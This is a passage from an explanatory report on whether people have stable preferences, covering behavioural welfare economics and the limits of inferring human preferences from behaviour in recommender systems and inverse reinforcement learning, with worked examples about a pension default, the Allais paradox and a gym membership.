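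People may also enjoy what they later say they regret. Someone who values learning about the climate may read sports news after work because, as Morewedge and colleagues suggest, it is all she can handle. If a survey the next morning reminds her of what she could have read, her regret may reflect her standards more than whether she enjoyed the evening. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, about 42 percent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most thought their phones made their lives better. Cutting back improved their concentration but had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The unwanted time may therefore have done many users little harm, though the test was short, lasting six weeks at most.

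A third objection is that when people say what they want, they describe the person they would like to be. A customer who orders a documentary and leaves it on the shelf may never have wanted to watch it much. Milkman and colleagues found that customers kept worthy films longer than other films, but that the gap shrank as they gained experience with the service. They took this as a sign that customers were learning to overcome present bias. Customers may instead have learned to stop ordering films that they only liked the idea of watching. In that case, what they watched had always been a better guide to their preferences than what they ordered.

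Agan and colleagues considered whether people had exaggerated their interest in posts from other groups to seem unprejudiced. They think this is unlikely, because participants did not know that the study was about discrimination, and because the same wish to look good should have produced a gap in the friend suggestions too. The Twitter users do not seem to have been trying to look better than they were either, since the tweets they asked for were as hostile to their opponents as those the algorithm chose.

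*It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech* (Sgarro and Ramachandran, 2025) argues that satisfaction surveys can also mislead, because people who have adapted to a poor service may say they are as content as those who have a good one, and constant requests for feedback give them little reason to reflect. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, it proposes judging platforms by what they enable people to do and whether people have reason to value it, but it does not explain how a platform would measure this.

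Morewedge and colleagues recommend using behaviour where it agrees with what people say and investigating where it does not. They also suggest training algorithms on behaviour over a longer period, so that an evening's viewing counts for less if the user cancels her subscription a month later. Milli and colleagues instead ranked tweets by users' stated preferences and, when a user rated several tweets equally, put the less hostile ones first. The researchers, rather than the users, chose hostility as the tie-breaker. This ranking greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing people more tweets from their own.

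## Is there a true preference behind the error

A platform that gives more weight to its users' considered choices is trying to get closer to what they really prefer. This assumes that there is something definite to get closer to, which economists and philosophers dispute. Take an employee, Maya, who would join her company's pension plan if enrolment were automatic but would stay out if she had to sign up. The plan is the same in both cases. The usual argument that she has made an error has four premises:

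1. Maya's choice varies with features of the situation, such as the default.
2. Those features have no bearing on her interests.
3. Beneath the variation, she has a stable preference that she would act on if she made no errors.
4. That preference defines her interests.

If all four are true, an economist, an employer or a preference learner should try to work out Maya's stable preference and satisfy it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

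Choices do vary in this way, since a change of default can more than double enrolment. Whether a feature of the choice affects someone's interests depends on the case. Goldin and Reck point out that a person who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not showing a framing effect, because the weather changes what she enjoys. A cola label may also be part of what the drinker enjoys. But the need to fill in a form has little to do with how well a pension would suit Maya.

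Still, knowing that a feature is irrelevant does not show which choice is wrong. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. Both groups could leave with the mug or the same sums of money, so the difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. To settle that, or to say which of Maya's choices is the error, an economist needs to know the person's stable preference, and the main dispute is over whether people have one.

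### The inner rational agent

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, all the relevant information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. One of their examples is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently.

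Infante and colleagues imagine a customer, Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front of the display. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If there were a correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment, he could apply it, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula must exist. Without one, he may have no overall ranking of the two and still feel drawn to whichever is at the front. Taking it would break no rule of reasoning, so removing all of Joe's errors need not remove the influence of the display.

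If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. We might have no way of discovering that ranking, and it would hardly count as a preference that Joe already had.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Like Kahneman in his criticism of Plott, they object that nobody has explained how the agent inside would reach consistent preferences about everything. They argue that slow, reflective thinking, which some economists might identify with this agent, evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and may mainly support it, so there is no reason to expect slow thinking to settle every choice by itself.

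They accept that some errors are easy to define. When suppliers sell the same electricity at different prices, a household that pays more than it needs to has made a mistake, because price ranks the offers objectively. Part of Maya's decision may be similar. If her employer matched her contributions and she could withdraw everything the next day, staying out would cost her the match. But if she cannot touch the money until she retires, she also has to weigh spending now against spending in old age, and price does not rank those options objectively.

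How much the objection matters for Maya depends on why she follows the default. If she never opened the letter about the plan, full attention might settle her choice, but more attention might not help if she read it carefully and still could not decide. The original default still influenced the employees in Afghanistan when they later had to make an active decision, which suggests that inattention is not always the whole explanation.

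### Correcting a patient's answers

The objection also applies to preference learners because, like some purification methods, they assume a behavioural model and invert it. Infante and colleagues discuss a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker designed for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient has given inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to his answers, allowing for people giving some probabilities too much or too little weight. She then replaces the patient's weights with the true probabilities and uses the result to choose for him.

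Infante and colleagues apply this method to the Allais paradox. In one situation, people choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In another, they choose between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain money in the first situation and the chance of $2.5 million in the second.

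Let u be the value of $500,000 to someone and U the value of $2.5 million, with nothing at zero. If she maximises her expected value, she takes the certain money only if

u > 0.10 · U + 0.89 · u, or 0.11 · u > 0.10 · U

and she takes the chance of $2.5 million in the other situation only if

0.10 · U > 0.11 · u

Both cannot be true, so at least one choice must change if she is to be consistent.

Suppose that u is 1 and U is 1.4, and that she treats chances of 10, 11 and 99 percent as if they were 19, 20 and 91 percent. Under prospect theory, the gamble in the first situation is worth 0.19 · 1.4 + (0.91 − 0.19) · 1, or about 0.99, so she prefers the certain money. In the second, the chance of $2.5 million is worth about 0.27 and the chance of $500,000 is worth 0.20, so prospect theory can account for both choices. With the true probabilities, however, the first gamble is worth 1.03, so the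 doctor would conclude that she should have taken it.

The statistician Leonard Savage originally made the same two choices. After thinking them over, he kept the certain money and changed his other choice, the opposite of the correction above. Either change would make the choices consistent, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to think Savage's was the only correct one. They also doubt that the original choices came from false beliefs about the probabilities, which were given in the questions. Prospect theory describes what people choose, but this does not show that they reason by weighting probabilities wrongly.

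Infante and colleagues do not object if the doctor treats her calculation as regularisation, that is, tidying inconsistent data so that a model can use them. She may need a consistent set of values to act, but she should not claim to have found preferences that the patient had all along. A developer could treat a reward function the same way.

### Prices from a social security number

If people lack settled preferences, irrelevant information should easily influence their choices. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested this with 55 MBA students and six products that cost about $70 on average in shops. Each student said whether she would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number. She then stated the most she would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. The averages for students with the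 lowest and highest digits were as follows:

| Product | Lowest fifth of students | Highest fifth of students |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth had only about 11 students, but the digits were significantly correlated with the prices for all six products. The students still had stable views about which products were better. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

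Ariely and colleagues explain how people can be consistent without having had a preference beforehand. Suppose a student's digits are 25, and she has only a vague idea that an average bottle of wine is worth between $5 and $30 to her. If she agrees to pay $25, she will remember that and offer more than $25 for the rare wine. Her later answers will fit her first one, even though she could have answered the first question differently. A learner could find a reward function that fits all her answers, but that would not show that she had these values before the experiment.

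Experience did not remove the effect. In another experiment, 132 people at MIT heard an unpleasant noise and stated how much they would have to be paid to hear it again for various lengths of time. Those who first considered a payment of 50 cents wanted 59.6 cents on average, while those who first considered 10 cents wanted 39.8 cents. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, and the gap between them did not shrink as they heard more noises. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers, reports that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

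*Anchoring in economics*, a later meta-analysis of 53 studies, finds a moderate effect overall, smaller than in the early studies. The effect was larger when the number was not random, perhaps because people took it as a hint about the product's price. In the few experiments that made the randomness obvious, for example by having people roll dice for the number, the number had almost no effect. A student who takes a high number as a sign that keyboards are expensive can reasonably offer more for one, so the MBA students' prices may have been less arbitrary than they look.

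The students agreed about which products were better, which also suggests that people can have stable preferences about some comparisons but not others. Maya may firmly prefer a cheap fund to an expensive one that holds the same shares, yet have no settled view on whether to save 5 percent of her pay. A learner that gives every option a score treats both comparisons as equally settled.

### Purification without an inner agent

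Some defenders of purification deny that it needs an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that the idea behind purification needs only structural rationality. An economist could then ask which preferences would make Maya's attitudes coherent, without assuming that a perfect reasoner inside her already holds them. This avoids the questionable psychology, but it may not give a unique answer, because Maya would be consistent whether she enrolled under both defaults or under neither.

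The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoid relying on hidden preferences in another way. Their framework defines welfare directly in terms of choice, instead of well-being or underlying objectives. They don't have to show that Maya would have a stable preference if she made no errors, but they do need a rule for choices that conflict.

### Respecting only consistent choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank option x above option y if and only if a person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. They then say that x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y. Suppose Maya can contribute 0, 5 or 10 percent of her pay. She keeps 0 percent when it is the default and 5 percent when that is the default, and she never chooses 10 percent when either of the others is available. The rule ranks both 0 and 5 percent above 10 percent but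 does not rank 0 and 5 percent against each other.

Under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. For example, if Maya ever chose 5 percent when 0 percent was available, a criterion that ranked 0 percent above 5 percent would overrule that choice.

Because the rule is so cautious, it often gives no ranking. If enrolment is 35 percent under one default and 90 percent under the other, the rule gives no ranking for at least 55 percent of workers, including Maya. As Goldin and Reck point out, these are the people whose behaviour depends on the default, so the rule is least helpful to an employer deciding which default to set. Companies also usually observe each worker under only one default, so they may not know which workers choose consistently.

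Bernheim and Rangel suggest getting more answers by ignoring choices people made when something impaired their attention, understanding or ability to carry out a decision. If Maya stayed in the plan only because she never opened her post, an economist could ignore that choice and conclude from her other one that she prefers to stay out. But if she had also failed to read the letter inviting her to sign up, he would have to ignore both choices and would learn nothing about her preference. He therefore needs evidence about how she made each choice. Infante and colleagues regard ignoring impaired choices as a way of purifying the data.

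Goldin and Reck estimate what people like Maya prefer. In data from an employer's pension plan, they found that among employees who chose consistently, a sizable majority preferred to enrol. Under plausible further assumptions, so did a majority of all employees, although those likely to leave within two years were more inclined to stay out. An employer could use these estimates to judge what Maya probably prefers, given how long she expects to stay. But Goldin and Reck assume that every employee prefers one option to the other, which Infante and colleagues dispute. If Maya has no settled preference, the estimates describe only other employees.

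### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman accepts purification as a way of measuring welfare but denies that satisfying a person's preferences is what makes her life go well. As Infante and colleagues explain, he defines a preference as a ranking of options that takes into account everything the person considers relevant to how much she values them. She may prefer something that is worse for her because she takes other people's needs into account or because she has false beliefs. Hausman thinks preferences are good evidence of welfare when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted, because people are then usually good judges of what will benefit them.

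Maya's choices probably fail this test. Hausman's examples of distortions include status quo bias, inertia, inattention and short-sightedness, which are common reasons for accepting a default. If one of these explains her behaviour, neither choice is good evidence. An adviser should try to remove the distortion, for example by explaining the plan and asking Maya to decide. If he can't, he should estimate directly how much she would benefit from saving.

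This would let an employer choose a default even if Maya has no stable preference. But the employer would need some other account of what is good for her, and people disagree about how much to give up now for comfort in old age. Infante and colleagues add that reasoning well may still leave some options unranked, which Hausman accepts. Explaining the plan to Maya might therefore not settle which option she prefers. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to Hausman's comment on their paper, they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

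Hausman also has reservations about using defaults to influence people. He and Brynn Welch argue that exploiting people's inertia weakens their control over their decisions, even if they benefit, whereas giving them reasons does not. On this view, an employer who thought enrolment was good for Maya could still have a reason to persuade her instead of enrolling her automatically.

### Opportunity instead of satisfaction

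Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, thinks economists should stop trying to satisfy preferences and instead judge an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people. In the simplest version, a person has at least as much opportunity if she keeps all her existing options and gains another. An economist can judge this without knowing which option she prefers or whether she would choose the same one tomorrow. Joe may know that he takes whatever is at the front of the counter and still want the cafeteria to offer both cake and fruit.

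Welfare economists usually address a planner who wants to make people better off. Sugden instead addresses the citizens themselves and asks which arrangements they could each agree to for their mutual benefit. He argues that this approach puts opportunity before welfare and before particular parts of welfare, such as health.

If Maya can enrol or leave equally easily under both defaults, she has the same opportunities under both. Sugden's criterion would count against removing her right to opt out, or hiding the form where she could not find it. But it gives her employer no reason to prefer one default to the other, even though the default will largely determine how much she saves. The evidence on choice overload raises another difficulty, because an extra option can sometimes leave people worse off.

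*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and identifies limitations in his alternative. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework, suitably interpreted, survives the criticisms, which therefore do not justify a proposal as radical as Sugden's. An economist can doubt that Maya has a hidden preference about enrolment and still think that welfare matters where her choices agree.

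### Recommenders and assistants

Developers of AI systems face the same choice between these views, often without discussing it. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) observes that researchers commonly describe recommender systems as estimating users' preferences to recommend items that are good for them. This description justifies the systems by their effect on welfare. The paper argues that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that later research has contradicted.

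A system that recommended pension plans would advise Maya to join or stay out depending on which default had applied to her, and could label either recommendation as personalised. If she has no settled preference, its first suggestion might lead her to form one, just as agreeing to pay $25 for a bottle of wine can shape a person's later offers. The system would then appear to have predicted her preference correctly.

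One response is to make recommendations only when there is enough evidence that they will help. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes that when it is unclear whether a trip would benefit a user, a recommender should either let her choose unaided or suggest something less likely to turn out badly. A travel app can easily stay out of the decision, but Maya's employer cannot do so by keeping the existing default, because that default also affects what she does. The employer would have to ask her for an active decision, and even then her answer could depend on the wording of the question.

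Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that a single score cannot represent values a person is unable to weigh against each other. For such cases, they suggest models that leave some options unranked or give them a range of scores. They consider learned reward functions suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For a general assistant, they propose standards that suit its role and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

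An assistant that followed the standards of a good pension adviser could help Maya without knowing which of her choices was the error. It might tell her what the default is, point out any match she would lose, and ask what she hopes to live on when she retires. But people would first have to agree on what a good adviser does. Some would want the assistant to press her to save, and others would want it to explain the plan and leave her alone. Under this proposal, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer as a research agenda, Maya's choices would help the assistant understand her but would not alone determine what it should do.

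## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preference from error

Suppose Maya does have a settled preference about her pension. An assistant that watched her for years might still be unable to work out what it is, because different preferences can produce the same behaviour when they come with different errors. For example, the low-saving household that Beshears and colleagues describe may be impatient or may have underestimated its future medical bills.

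Preference and error can explain the same data equally well. In an invented example, two households each divide 100 between spending now and saving for old age, when both will have medical bills of 20. Savings earn no interest, and satisfaction in each period rises with the logarithm of spending. A household then does best if its later spending divided by its present spending equals the weight it gives to old age.

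| | Impatient household | Patient household |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on old age | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Medical bills it expects | 20 | 0 |
| Spending now | 60 | 60 |
| Savings | 40 | 40 |
| Other spending it expects in old age | 20 | 40 |
| Savings it would choose with a correct forecast | 40 | 52 |

A researcher would see both households save 40. If she assumed people forecast correctly, she would conclude that both give old age a weight of one third. She would see no reason to help either, although the patient household would save 12 more if it knew what was coming. Data on thousands more households of the same two kinds would not change her conclusion.

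### Any preference can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns what she wants into what she does. The planner contains all her reasoning and all her errors. Together they produce her policy π, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation:

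p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows her policy π perfectly, so it has nothing more to gain from watching her. It still has to work out the planner p and the reward function R, which is like recovering two numbers from their product. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner that ignores R and always outputs π will fit any R.

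At least five explanations fit Maya's policy of joining the plan only when enrolment is automatic:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To be in the plan | She keeps the default |
| To be out of the plan | She keeps the default |
| To do exactly what she does under each default | She picks what she wants most |
| To do the opposite of what she does under each default | She picks what she wants least |
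| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed rule |

The last three look absurd, but no observation of Maya could rule them out. To construct the fully rational explanation, give a score of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. She then always gets the highest possible score. Reversing the sign of every score gives an explanation in which she always does the worst thing available. The same trick works on any explanation, including the correct one. If −p is the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its opposite, then

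−p(−R) = p(R) = π

so a person who pursues R with ordinary human errors behaves exactly like one who wants the reverse and is terrible at getting it.

An assistant that makes no assumptions about Maya's planner therefore cannot protect her from serious mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss will be at least half that of the worst possible mistake under some reward function compatible with her behaviour. Suppose Maya has two options, and getting the wrong one would leave her 2 units worse off. An assistant that tossed a coin would leave her 1 unit worse off on average, whichever option she preferred, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case average loss.

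### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies its planner and reward function. They argue that, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But adding a few lines to that program is enough to produce the fully rational explanation, so that explanation must be close to the simplest possible.

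Suppose the shortest program for Maya's policy has 1,000,000 characters and each extra step takes 100. Any explanation that fits then needs at least 999,900 characters, and the fully rational one needs at most 1,000,100. The correct explanation and its mirror image are also almost the same length, because they differ by only two minus signs. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones in which people are fully rational.

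The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since anyone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Occam's razor still fails if we count a program's running time as well as its length, because the absurd explanations can also run about as fast as the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. A correct explanation would have to specify the size of every bias and account for why an irrelevant number affects offers for chocolate more than offers for wine. People also disagree about which choices are errors, as they do over the Allais paradox, and nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour. In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer called an earlier version of this assumption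 strong and unjustified, but found the researchers' reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

The conjecture may be wrong. A correct explanation of Maya could be very complicated without being more complicated than her behaviour. Her brain produces that behaviour, and if it contains something like preferences and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for her policy might describe exactly those. The correct explanation could then be slightly shorter than the absurd ones, which add a few lines to that program. But an assistant that relied on this would be choosing Maya's pension based on a tiny difference in program length, which a different programming language might reverse.

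Another objection is that the argument would undermine physics too, because one could replace any law of nature with a list of everything that happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that when two physical theories always make the same predictions, scientists can use either. The assistant can likewise use any of the explanations of Maya if it only has to predict what she will do. But when it has to act for her, it matters a great deal whether she wants to be in the plan.

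### When the learner knows the bias

A learner may do better if it knows how a person chooses. If she is Boltzmann-rational and discounts the future at a known, constant rate, the problem largely disappears. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that several reward functions will still fit her behaviour, but all of them rank her possible courses of action in the same order. The learner can therefore pick any of them.

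The same researchers show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that this is no longer true when a person's impatience varies with the delay. Partial identifiability means that several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, however much data the learner has. In their example, someone decides whether to buy a gym membership, which scores −1. If she buys it, she decides whether to exercise, which scores −16 and leads to benefits worth 30 in the next period. She can go home at either point, for a score of 0. She divides any score t periods away by 1 + t. This is a form of hyperbolic discounting, another way of modelling present bias.

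At the start, buying a membership and using it is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

to her, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and going home looks better.

Skalse and Abate describe three ways such a person could behave. A resolute person sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys it expecting to exercise, but then goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she does not buy it. All three have the same reward function and discounting. Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise to each type and ask what a learner could infer from the resulting behaviour.

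Suppose the learner knows that a customer is naive, that she divides by 1 + t and that her Boltzmann parameter β is 1. It still cannot distinguish someone who wants the benefits of exercise from someone who just likes being a member:

| | Wants the benefits | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Score for buying the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Score for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Score for the later benefits | 30 | 0 |
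| Value of buying, at the start | +1 | +1 |
| Value of exercising, once a member | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total if she buys and exercises | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total if she buys and goes home | −1 | +1 |

Both customers buy the membership 73 percent of the time and, once they have it, exercise 27 percent of the time. But a coach who weighed the future and the present equally should push only one of them to exercise.

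Skalse and Abate prove that such ambiguity is almost unavoidable. Their theorem applies to all three types of person and to any discount function d, where d(t) is the weight she gives to something t periods away. The task must end after a limited number of steps, and her choices must affect where she ends up. Let γ be the constant discount factor that a system will use when it acts for her. Unless

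d(1) / d(0) = γ

every reward function has a counterpart that produces exactly the same behaviour but makes a different course of action best under γ. For the gym customer, d(1)/d(0) is 1/2, so the theorem covers every constant rate except one that halves the value of a benefit with each period of delay. A separate theorem covers that case too, but only for some tasks.

The theorem also applies to people whose impatience is steady. A worker who discounts at 5 percent a year has a d(1)/d(0) of about 0.95. If an economist thinks her pension should be discounted at 0.1 percent, γ is about 0.999, and her behaviour is not enough to show which plan is best for her at that rate. So deciding how patient the system should be does not determine what it should do, even if the learner has estimated the worker's own impatience exactly.

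The theorem guarantees that a misleading counterpart exists, but not that it is plausible. Probably few people buy a gym membership for the pleasure of having one, and a learner that started with this assumption would favour the explanation that the customer wants the benefits. But that assumption cannot come from the customer's record at the gym.

### Learning preferences and errors together

Some researchers have built learners that start with assumptions about which preferences and errors are likely, then look for combinations that fit the person's behaviour. The learner built by Evans and colleagues, which inferred from Alice's route that she might have given in to doughnuts, can also allow for false beliefs. Alice may not have known that a nearer doughnut shop was open, or she may prefer the doughnuts at the one she chose. Beth, who took the long way to the vegetarian café, may have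 been avoiding temptation or heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she was sure the shop would be open, but it is no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed.

Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain Alice's route and 40 to explain Beth's, without telling them what either woman liked or knew. The learner's three most plausible kinds of explanation for each route matched the participants'. False beliefs and ordinary tastes ranked above temptation, partly because temptation fits only a narrow range of tastes. Another 50 people judged the person who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, and 54 percent thought she preferred the café. This was close to the learner's 0.59, but the margin of error was 7 points, so their answers were also consistent with an even split. The learner can therefore list reasonable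 explanations, but it cannot identify the correct one from a few routes.

It could also consider only the errors its designers had thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example of how assuming the wrong error could mislead it. A student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it because she underestimated the work. A learner that instead explained her behaviour by present bias might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night.

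Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network. They simulated people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some of the simulated people were rational, and others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or too confident or too cautious about where a move would take them. There was also a version of each with Boltzmann noise. The researchers used 8,000 demonstrations to infer the rewards, and measured how much of the maximum reward a system would get if it acted on the result:

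| How the learner modelled the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed people were perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assumed people were Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learned it from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, with no such starting point | 3% |

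Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the researchers supplied either some known rewards or the assumption that people were roughly rational. Without either, the learner was very bad at finding the rewards but the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls of the grids, it predicted 72 percent of a rational person's moves, compared with 64 percent for the learner that had started from a rational planner. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because a learner can predict someone well even when its planner and reward function are both wrong. A developer therefore cannot use accurate predictions to check whether a system has understood what people want.

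The neural network was also a poor substitute for exact calculation. With a rational person, a learner that calculated her plans exactly obtained 98 percent of the maximum reward, compared with about 87 percent for the learned planners. The exact learner assumed that people were rational, and it obtained only about 9 percent when an otherwise rational person chose with Boltzmann noise. But it obtained at least 87 percent with every biased person who chose without noise. In these grids, a biased person usually reached the best square eventually, which was enough to identify it. The tasks may therefore have understated the harm from bias, since most of the biases described earlier in this report make people miss the best option altogether.

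### Errors that reveal preferences

A learner that knows how a person makes mistakes can use those mistakes to infer what the person wants. A perfectly rational person will choose A over B every time, whether she likes A slightly more or far more. If she sometimes chooses B by mistake, and does so less often the more she prefers A, the learner can estimate the strength of her preference from how often she chooses B.

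*Human irrationality* tests this idea with simulated people who had one of 64 possible reward functions. The simulations covered eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. For seven of them, at some strength, a learner that knew the person's bias got more information from that person than from a perfectly rational one. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

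In another simulation, a driver has to merge between two cars. A far-sighted driver merges in much the same way however much she values speed, so her driving reveals almost nothing about her preferences. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by leaving the road, while one who cares less merges normally. The learner had to work out which of four possible reward functions the driver had, and watching the short-sighted driver gave it about half the information it needed.

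The benefit depends on knowing the bias, though not perfectly. When a learner treated systematically irrational people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guesses. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and a learner that modelled the wrong form of short-sightedness still did better than one that ignored it. The researchers simulated people with a single, chosen bias, but a real driver may be short-sighted, overconfident and distracted at once.

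### How much a wrong model costs

No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, and even a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the preferences it infers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for cases where a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Someone could behave almost exactly as the learner assumes and still lead it to a very wrong reward function, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

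The proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at precisely the actions that the learner happens to observe. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to be like this. They also prove a more reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

Here D is the average divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, a standard measure that is zero when the two agree. The constant c measures how sharply the data favour one reward function over others. The result requires that if an option becomes less attractive as its reward rises, raising the reward further never makes it more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but many common biases satisfied it in their simulations. In those simulations, and in tests with demonstrations from real people, small errors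 in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

This is a reason to improve behavioural models, but it does not show that the usual ones are good enough. In the invented example, workers underestimate the risk of their employer's stock. Given how much they really value the diversified fund, the learner's model would predict that 75 percent of them choose it, but only 25 percent do. The divergence is about 0.55, and the inferred difference in value is wrong by 2.20, or 4.84 when squared. The bound allows an error this large because the model was already very inaccurate.

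Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They derive exact conditions for when a model tolerates a given kind of error, and conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure errors in the reward function. Hong and colleagues compare the scores directly, but Skalse and Abate point out that two reward functions can have nearly equal scores and opposite rankings. Doubling every score can also produce a large difference in scores without changing any decision. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), could classify two reward functions only as equivalent or not. Their newer measure runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 only when both reward functions rank all courses of action in the same order.

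Suppose people would choose the better of two options 51 percent of the time, but a slight bias reduces the share to 49 percent. With β = 1, the learner infers a difference of −0.04 when the true one is +0.04. The squared error is only 0.0064, but the error by Skalse and Abate's measure is 1, the maximum, because the ranking has reversed. If a system uses the estimate for a single choice, the mistake leaves the person 0.04 worse off. If the system can keep pursuing whatever scores higher, getting the ranking right matters much more than getting the size of the difference right.

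A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake can be catastrophic. It is also easy to make. For example, a Medicare patient who does not know she can switch plans has only one option, but the programme's records list several.

### What could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as an error. It cannot derive these from behaviour. People can judge each other's preferences and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Economists who estimate preferences with structural models have to state theirs explicitly.

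The common assumption that people are roughly rational rules out the mirror-image explanations, because someone who always does the opposite of what she wants is far from rational. But it does not help with the two households. Taken strictly, it favours the wrong answer for the patient one, because impatience would explain its low savings without any error. A learner that looks for the most rational explanation will tend to record mistakes as preferences.

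Researchers can also start with choices where they already know what people want, as Shah and colleagues did in their most successful test. For example, investors choosing between identical index funds presumably want lower fees, so their choices show how people respond to marketing and confusing documents. A learner could then correct for the same errors where it does not know what people want. This works only if people make similar errors in both settings. They may not, since present bias about work is only weakly linked to present bias about money.

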